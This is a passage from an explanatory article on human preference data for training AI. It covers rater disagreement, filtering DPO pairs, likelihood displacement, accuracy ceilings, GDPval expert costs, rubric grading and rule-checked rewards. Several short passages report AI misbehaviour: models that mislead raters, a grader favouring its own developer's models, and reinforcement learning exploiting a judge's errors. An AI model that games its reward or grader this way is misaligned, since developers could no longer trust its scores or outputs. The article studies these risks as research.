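
These gains are too large and consistent to dismiss, but both teams chose how much to remove using results on their test prompts, which inflates the filtered models' scores. Lin and colleagues chose the size of their random subsets the same way, so the last column is the fairer comparison, and filtering still scores 6 to 11 points higher there. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores in the table from another paper. In their own runs, training on the difficult pairs lowered scores by about 9 points on average across four models. They also acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. The benchmark's length correction reduces the gains over DPO from 16 and 10 points to 12 and 7.

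The two filters remove different pairs. Lin and colleagues ignore the direction of the gap, so their filter keeps a pair whose label the reward model strongly contradicts and drops a near-tie. The filter in Gao and colleagues' study removes pairs with contradicted labels first, because those have the highest loss. Better results from both filters don't show that toss-ups in particular are harmful.

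Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They compare the usual loss, which uses one label, with a loss that uses the true share of raters who prefer each answer, and find that the two differ least when preferences are strong. But their derivation assumes that the label always goes to the more popular answer. A single rater's vote sometimes goes to the other answer, and the usual loss averaged over such votes equals the loss that uses the true share. The argument therefore works for majority labels, while most pairs in Anthropic's data have a single vote.

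Their results also show signs of exaggeration. The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test labels, but they predicted winners with higher probabilities. Lin and colleagues treat the higher probabilities as an improvement, but wider gaps between reward scores would be enough to produce them, as in the 5–0 example.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are too subtle for the model, rather than mostly mislabelled. Their evidence is that reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset didn't help. However, reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 40% of the labels they reversed had been wrong, 60% would be wrong afterwards, and if the pairs were toss-ups, reversing their labels would make no difference.

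The paper has better evidence from Qwen models of three sizes. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 81% for the largest (14 billion). Larger models could evidently learn from pairs that made smaller ones worse. A developer who permanently deletes difficult pairs may lose data that the next model could use, so it is better to flag the pairs and keep them.

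Some results support keeping at least some close pairs. In Lin and colleagues' study, performance fell again when they removed too much data, which they attribute to the remaining preferences being too simple. Lee, Kim and colleagues got good results with pairs of strong answers that were close in quality. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Lightning* that easy pairs can do harm. Their training data for a video reward model included 30,000 pairs in which both videos came from the same generator, often with similar quality, and 12,000 easier pairs of a real and a generated video. From the easier pairs, the model learned superficial signs of generated video and became less sensitive to small differences in quality.

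Cheng and colleagues kept the close pairs and instead limited how much the obvious ones affect training. An obvious pair stops affecting training once its gap exceeds the running average for close pairs. Their reward model was more accurate than earlier ones, but it also had a new design and new data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit.

### Similar answers in DPO

The best case for dropping some pairs comes from a side effect of DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. The lost probability moves to other outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

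In a demonstration with one-word answers, training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model, so pushing them apart cancels most of what they share, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors for each answer, giving $S_+$ for the preferred answer and $S_-$ for the other, and calculate

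$$\text{CHES} = S_+ \cdot S_- - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two answers in a pair are more similar. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the collapse in refusals and worked better than adding a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred answer. Simpler measures, such as overlap in wording, did not identify the harmful pairs.

This is a reason to drop similar answers from DPO even when every rater agrees about them. Dropping them also discards some correct and important labels, as in the earlier example of swapping "detergent" for "bleach". A separate reward model can still use such a pair, because it assigns scores and has no probabilities to displace. For similar answers on which raters were evenly split, a soft label may be enough. DPO starts with every gap at zero, which is already the target for an even split, so the pair has no effect at first.

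### Getting a better label

Relabelling makes sense when one answer is better and the original raters missed it. Collecting more votes from similar raters is an inefficient way to find out which answer is better. If crowd workers are right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of five is right 76% of the time, and it takes about 17 votes to reach 90%. An expert who is right 90% of the time is therefore cheaper if they charge less than about 17 times the price of a crowd vote. If the workers tend to make the same mistakes, extra votes help less, which strengthens the case for an expert.

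Automatic relabelling costs almost nothing but has improved results much less than dropping pairs. Gao and colleagues used a reward model to correct the labels it classified as wrong, and the win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama 3. Smoothing the labels, which assumed each was right 60% of the time, gave 12.7% for Mistral and 14.8% for Llama 3. A reward model is better used to select pairs for an expert, who should also review a random sample of the rest.

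### A rule for each cause

The right treatment depends on why the votes split, which the tests described earlier can show for a sample of pairs.

| What the tests show | What to do | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A rater fails repeats of obvious pairs and known-answer items | Drop that rater's votes, keep the pairs and replace the votes | Removing honest minority views if the test is agreement with other raters |
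| More time, tools or expertise moves votes towards one answer | Get a new label from better judges | Expert time; experts can also be wrong |
| Careful, qualified raters still split evenly and often call the answers equal | Keep the pair as a tie or an even soft label | Many votes per pair, or a sample that stands for similar pairs |
| Raters repeat their own choices but groups disagree | Keep rater codes and model the groups | Several votes from each person |
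| Both answers are bad | Leave the pair out and write or generate a better answer | New answers and new votes |
| The cause is unknown | Use a soft label from all the votes | Shared errors stay in the data |

Careless votes should be discarded first, because every other treatment relies on the vote shares. If four careful raters each have a 75% chance of choosing a given answer and a fifth rater guesses at random, the average share is 70% and the log-odds gap between the answers falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Removing the guesser restores the gap, but removing whoever disagreed with the majority would make it too large.

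When raters have missed a difference, the new label should replace their votes rather than be added to them. Suppose five raters voted 3–2 for an answer that recommends washing a jumper with bleach over one that recommends wool detergent. If a textile conservator then picks the detergent answer and the project adds that vote to the original five, the result is a 3–3 tie.

Disagreements caused by differing values take the most work to handle, because averaging the raters' preferences gives a label that fits nobody. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on the soft label learns a gap of 0.32 in favour of short answers, but the true gaps are 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second. A reward model that receives the group as an input can learn both. If the project can't identify the groups, a soft label is still better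 than a majority label, which counts the 40% as mistaken.

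## What low agreement implies for training on human preferences

A reward model can be more than 60% accurate even if the raters whose votes it was trained on agree on only 60% of pairs. It can match individual raters more often than they match one another, and it can pick the better answer more often than any of them. Low agreement still limits the score a model can get when developers test it against human votes. It also makes each vote less informative, so training needs more of them. Errors that raters share limit the model's accuracy too, and collecting more votes doesn't fix them.

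### The best possible score against human votes

Suppose a share $q$ of all possible raters would choose the first answer in a pair. The best a predictor can do is name the answer that most of them prefer, which matches a new rater with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. The average over all pairs is the agreement ceiling, the highest score any predictor could reach:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q,\,1-q)\big]$$

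Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the equivalent formula for any number of labels and points out that a predictor's accuracy can exceed the agreement between raters, because a predictor can always side with the majority while a human rater is sometimes in the minority. If, in each pair, 80% of raters prefer the same answer, two raters agree on 68% of pairs on average, but a predictor that always picks the popular answer matches a new rater on 80%.

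For two-way choices, pairwise agreement $A$ narrows down where the ceiling can be:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling on how often a reward model can match rater labels lies between the earlier limits on average rater accuracy. The lower limit applies when the pairs are a mix of obvious ones and toss-ups, and the upper applies when all pairs are equally hard. In Anthropic's chat data, crowdworkers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, but reward models have matched 66% to 72% of the labels. If crowdworkers agree with one another at the same rate, the ceiling is between 63% and 75%, so those scores are possible.

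The ceiling also depends on the number of votes behind each test label. In the 80% example, the same predictor would match the majority of five raters on 94% of pairs and the majority of a very large group on all of them. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of votes per label.

A predictor can score well against human votes by reproducing the raters' mistakes. The raters described earlier were 90% accurate on four in five pairs, but on the rest they chose a fluent, wrong answer 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with one of these raters on 74% of pairs. A reward model that had learned to prefer the fluent answer on those pairs would agree on 90%, so a developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would pick the worse one.

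### Two ceilings for graphic design

Zhu and colleagues publish two ceilings for TASTE, the dataset in which groups of five designers compared AI-generated images. They describe the first, 74.1%, as the rate at which one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it also counts the designer's own vote. In a 3–2 split, the formula counts three designers as agreeing with the majority, although for each of those three, the other four designers are tied 2–2.

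| Vote split | Share of pairs | Score with own vote counted | Score with own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average for TASTE | | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| Average for coin-flippers | | 68.75% | 50% |

The last column is a new calculation, which counts a tie among the other four designers as half a match. It puts an individual designer at about 60%, not 74%. The coin-flip row shows why the difference matters. By the published formula, five people who never looked at the images would score 68.75%, so the designers' 74.1% is only about five points better than guessing. (Zhu and colleagues give the coin-flip baseline as 62.5%, but that is how often five coin-flippers split 3–2.)

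Their second ceiling, 76.7%, is for an ideal predictor that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. Raters who flipped coins would produce a ceiling of 68.75% by this method too, although nobody can predict a coin flip more than half the time. The method counts every 4–1 vote as a real preference, but raters flipping coins would split 4–1 on 31% of pairs.

A better estimate has to allow for majorities that arise by chance, so it depends on how many pairs are toss-ups. The figures below are also new calculations, based on three of the mixes that fitted the TASTE vote splits earlier.

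| Possible mix of pairs | Best score against one new designer | Best score against a five-vote majority | New designer's score against a five-vote majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% coin flips, the rest at 79% accuracy | 64% | 70% | 62% |
| A smooth range from close to obvious | 66% | 76% | 61% |
| 4% obvious, the rest at 67% accuracy | 68% | 80% | 62% |

The published ceiling of 76.7% is a reasonable guess for the middle row, but the true value could be several points higher or lower. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 78% as a likely error, such as test data leaking into training. If the last row is right, a model could reach 80% without any such error.

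The last column changes how well their model seems to have done. They trained a small network on TASTE that reached 61.1%, which they describe as approaching the ceiling of 74.1%. If they tested it against five-vote majorities, it was already about as good as an additional designer. But a designer's match rate is only 11 or 12 points above chance, and an ideal predictor could still do 9 to 19 points better. Nine existing systems, including six general vision-language models, scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, clearly below a single designer.

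### Estimating a ceiling from three votes

Most datasets have fewer votes per item than TASTE, which makes the ceiling harder to estimate. One approach is to assume a simple model of rater error and correct for it. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, did this for travel plans. Their 203 travel experts judged 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair choosing the first route, the second or neither. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. Assuming that each expert picks the true label with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the other two at random,

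$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

so $r$ is 83.9%. The team's automatic scoring system agreed with the experts on 60.3% of pairs. After correcting for expert error, they put its accuracy at 68.9%, or 82% of the human level.

That last figure is misleadingly high, because choosing between the two routes by coin flip would match the experts 50% of the time, which the same formulas would convert to 66% of the human level. The correction is also too large, because it treats the 60.3% as agreement with a single expert. The team actually measured agreement with the majority of three experts, on pairs where most of them chose a route. If individual experts are right 84% of the time, those majority labels are right at least 96% of the time, and correcting for the remaining errors raises 60.3% only to about 61%.

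Qu and colleagues check their error model by predicting how often all three experts agree. The model predicts 59.4%, and the actual rate was 59.0%. But if 43% of pairs were obvious and experts guessed between the two routes on the rest, two experts would still agree on 71.7% of pairs and all three on 57.5%, which is within sampling error of the actual rate. More than half the pairs would then have no true winner for the correction to recover.

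Inoshita's approach makes fewer assumptions about truth. It splits the annotators of each text into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group's votes and tests the classifier on the other's. No vote is used for both, which prevents the mistake in TASTE's first ceiling. But a text with three votes then has only two for estimating the ceiling and one for the test.

With so few votes, the estimated ceiling on accuracy depends heavily on the statistical method. Raw vote shares exaggerate consensus, since three people who choose at random between two labels produce an average majority of 75%. On GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each, the lowest possible error rate for seven groups of emotions was estimated at 25.8% using raw shares and 39.1% using a method that corrects for small samples. One classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which leaves 13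 points of possible improvement under the first estimate and none under the second.

Splitting the annotators gave estimates from 38% to an impossible 103% for the share of the classifier's errors that no model could have avoided. The only claim Inoshita considers safe is that at least a third were unavoidable. Even that claim depends on a simple model of annotation noise, but reporting a range is much more honest than reporting a single ceiling. For a dataset of offensive posts with five annotators each, two estimates were 41% and 64%, still too far apart to show how much a better model could improve.

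When rater disagreement sets a low limit on how well a system can score, that limit can also distract from an ordinary failure. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe streets in northern England looked. Disagreement between people limited the possible correlation with their ratings to 0.737, but the system reached only 0.262, so something other than disagreement was holding it back. A version that had done 44% better on the standard benchmark reached 0.250.

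### What a label near 50% accuracy is worth

A vote from a rater who is barely better than chance contains some information, but very little. Count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The long-run average is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy, and the average of $n$ votes typically misses it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $p$ is near 50%. For the signal to stand out from that random error, $n$ has to grow in proportion to

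$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At 75% accuracy, $(2p-1)^2$ is 0.25, and at 55% it is 0.01, so a label at 55% accuracy is worth about 1/25 as much as one at 75%.

| Rater accuracy | Value of one label, compared with 75% accuracy | Independent votes for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.006 | About 1,700 |
| 55% | 0.04 | About 270 |
| 60% | 0.16 | About 65 |
| 65% | 0.36 | About 27 |
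| 75% | 1 | 9 |

Small improvements in accuracy are therefore very valuable near the bottom of the range. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% makes each label four times as informative. If spending ten more minutes on each comparison achieved this, the extra time would be worth paying for unless it more than quadrupled the price per comparison.

Low accuracy does the most harm when the difference between two answers is important but hard to see, such as a dangerous instruction in the fifth step of a cleaning guide. It matters less when the answers are nearly equal in quality, because choosing the worse one does little harm.

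### Why independent mistakes do not cap learning

Combining enough independent votes can produce a good label even when the individual votes are unreliable. But a developer whose raters are right only 65% of the time doesn't need 27 votes on every pair, because a model can also learn from votes on similar pairs.

Suppose that 10,000 pairs each contain one safe answer and one with a dangerous instruction. One rater judges each pair, and raters choose the safe answer in 65% of the pairs. A reward model that can recognise dangerous instructions will learn that people prefer the safe answer about 65% of the time, with a margin of error of one percentage point. It will then score the safe answer higher on every pair, even though the raters were wrong on 35% of them. On a test set labelled the same way, its measured accuracy would be only about 65%, because about 35% of the test labels would be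 wrong.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They assume that each label has a fixed chance of being reversed, which may differ between the two classes but not between items in the same class. If the chance is $\varepsilon$ for both, they train on the corrected loss that robust DPO later adapted for preferences. With $n$ noisy labels, the trained model $\hat f$ then has an expected loss on correct labels, $R(\hat f)$, that is close to the lowest loss of any model in the chosen class $\mathcal{F}$. For common classes of model, the difference shrinks like this:

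$$R(\hat f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\text{constant}}{(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}}$$

If labeling mistakes are random, the difference goes to zero as $n$ grows, as long as the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below 50%. Since $1-2\varepsilon = 2p-1$, the number of labels needed to keep the difference fixed grows in proportion to $1/(2p-1)^2$ as $p$ approaches 50%.

The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that depend on what the answers contain. If raters are right more than half the time on every kind of pair, a flexible model with enough data will still learn to rank the answers correctly. But if most raters are wrong on a recognisable kind of pair, the model will learn to make the same mistake. Even with unlimited votes from the raters who fall for fluent answers on a fifth of pairs, a model would be right on only 80% of pairs, compared with 74% for the raters themselves.

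In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers trained large models on labels from much smaller ones to test whether strong models can outperform weak supervisors. The large models usually ended up more accurate than their supervisors. But when the researchers trained reward models for ChatGPT this way, the large models typically closed only about a tenth of the gap between the small supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. These results are old, but they are a reason not to assume that a capable model will correct for its supervisor's mistakes.

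### When experts need an hour for each comparison

The best-known attempt to judge AI on demanding professional work is OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents or revenue forecasts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own versions of the work. Other experts in each occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which, on 220 of the tasks. (They may sometimes have guessed, because Grok's answers occasionally mentioned its name.)

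Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, which would cost about $86 at typical wages for the occupation. The 780 votes needed to detect a 55% preference would cost about $67,000 at $86 each. If an expert vote that is right 75% of the time is worth $86, one that is right 55% of the time is worth about $3.40.

The experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Both figures give partial credit for ties. A win for the model scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and agreement between two scores is

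$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. If a fifth of votes were ties and the others split evenly, chance agreement would be 52% by this measure, compared with 36% if only exact matches counted. The 70.8% is therefore not comparable with agreement rates that treat a tie as a separate label.

The five-point gap between the experts' and the grader's agreement rates could reflect a larger gap in accuracy. If all comparisons are equally hard and ties are ignored, these rates imply experts are right 82% of the time and the grader 74%. The grader also did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The team links this to evidence that models favour their own answers.

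Agreement was highest for the weaker models because experts could easily tell the models' work from a professional's. Experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons. If two experts each preferred the professional's work 87.5% of the time and otherwise voted independently, they would agree on 78% of comparisons. As a model's work approaches the professional's in quality, this source of agreement disappears, even if the experts are as skilled as before.

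Models have since improved well past that point. In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

Scores this high are hard to interpret when experts disagree so often. If experts were right 82% of the time, a model that did better work than the professional on every task would still lose 18% of the votes. Experts probably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is much better, so the highest score a model could get may be above 82%. Still, GPT-5.5's remaining losses are poor evidence that professionals did better on 15% of the tasks. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their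 ratings.

### Whether training stalls when models outgrow their raters

Preference training needs more labels as models improve, because it relies on comparisons between answers from similar models, and these get harder to judge as both answers get better. If rater accuracy falls from 65% to 55%, a project needs nine times as many labels to learn the same amount. At 52%, it needs 56 times as many as at 65%. At GDPval prices, this much labeling would soon be unaffordable.

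Errors that raters share are a greater threat than cost. When raters can no longer check an answer, they rely on surface features, and training then rewards those features. It is still unclear how often this happens in practice, as the dispute over models that mislead raters showed.

A model can still learn from raters who are no better than it is at the task. Their independent mistakes average out, and judging work is usually easier than doing it. In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review the result for the first time. Someone who couldn't write a proof or program may still notice that one version fails. Raters can also get better tools, although the trials of AI assistance described earlier found modest gains and some misplaced trust.

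The effect of training on human preferences depends on what kind of mistakes raters make as tasks get harder. If raters are increasingly unsure but still right slightly more often than wrong, the model improves more slowly and training it becomes more expensive. If they are increasingly confident and wrong, the model stops improving or gets worse on those tasks, however many votes the developer buys. The developer can find out which is happening by including items with known answers.

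In matters of taste, if the aim is to make something most people like, such as a poster, people's preferences are the standard. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model has better judgment than its raters as a group. A model can become better than any individual at predicting those preferences, as the TASTE network may be close to doing, but its predictions can't show that everyone is wrong about which poster they like.

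### Breaking judgements into criteria

Developers can avoid some of these problems by replacing one overall verdict with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses the same agreement measure as GDPval but applies it to individual pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of these verdicts, and an automated grader agreed with people on 96.2%.

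In *MKA*, the grader disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, while people disagreed with one another on 0.2%. *MKA* describes the grader as reaching 96.4% of the human ceiling, but its disagreement rate was nineteen times the human one. An error rate of 3.8% is probably fine for comparing models. It is riskier when the grader supplies the training reward, because reinforcement learning will favour any kind of answer that the grader wrongly passes.

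Rubrics help much less when the criteria require judgement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders gave partial credit for answers to business cases. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. An automated judge came within ten points of a human grader 40% of the time and scored answers 6.4 points higher on average. The paper sensibly does not claim that automated and human scores are interchangeable.

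Raters seem to disagree most about partly correct answers. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people graded physics exams. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for clearly strong or weak students but 0.28 for those in the middle. The size of the drop means little, because the middle group had only three students and this measure is always lower when people's work is of similar quality. But its direction fits the lower agreement seen on preference pairs whose two responses are close in quality.

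High agreement on a rubric also doesn't show that the rubric covers what matters. Two graders could agree perfectly that the jumper answer has six steps, a friendly tone and correct spelling without either of them checking the bleach.

### Rewards that a computer can check

In some fields, a program can replace human raters by running code against tests, comparing a number with the known solution or checking a formal proof. Rater accuracy then no longer limits training, although a faulty test can still reward bad answers.

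TripScore applies such checks to travel planning, which also involves taste. Qu and colleagues first trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5.4 travel plans that had passed automatic checks. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based only on rule-based checks, such as whether attractions are open at the planned time and whether the stops are close together. They left out the criteria that needed an AI judge, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

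| Model | Full score, simple requests | Full score, free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| Open model after imitating GPT-5.4's plans | 1.70 | 1.89 |
| Open model after reinforcement learning | 1.87 | 2.20 |

The student matched or slightly exceeded its teacher after imitation alone, probably because the automatic checks had removed the teacher's bad plans. Reinforcement learning increased its lead. However, the full score includes the rules that the team trained on, so it favours the student.

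Expert votes are a better test, and they were less one-sided. Experts preferred a closed commercial model's plans to the open model's 70.1% of the time before the training and 47.7% afterwards. The reported p-value of 0.628 implies about 150 comparisons, so the true rate after training could be from about 40% to 56%. The open model had caught up, but the votes don't show that it was better. Each training result also comes from a single run.

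Progress in mathematics is the clearest evidence that AI development as a whole hasn't stalled at the level of ordinary raters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of math problems with checkable answers, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on that tier, although the newer result is for a second version of the test. Crowdworkers choosing between two attempts at such problems would mostly be guessing. The announcement credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewards based on checkable answers.

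### Where human judgement remains

Even TripScore needed people to decide what makes a good trip. Its rules can measure how full each day is and how far apart the attractions are, but not how much either should count. TripScore used the experts' 1,468 verdicts to set 13 weights, and a well-paced schedule counts seven times as much as visiting famous landmarks. The weights therefore also reflect the experts' disagreements. In repeated samples of the data, the scoring system's agreement with experts varied from 53% to 67%.

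Someone also has to look for flaws that the automatic checks miss. A program can confirm that a contract contains every required clause, but a lawyer may see that one of them defeats the client's purpose. This kind of review is slow and experts will often disagree about the result, so it is best saved for a random sample of the work that passes every automatic check, because the flaws the reward misses will be in that work.

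Advice on health, money or relationships is even harder to judge, because the outcome may take years to appear and people can reasonably want different things. Developers will probably keep relying on preference votes in these areas for some time, at the accuracy and cost described above. They can at least check the factual parts separately, so that raters vote only on what depends on their own preferences.
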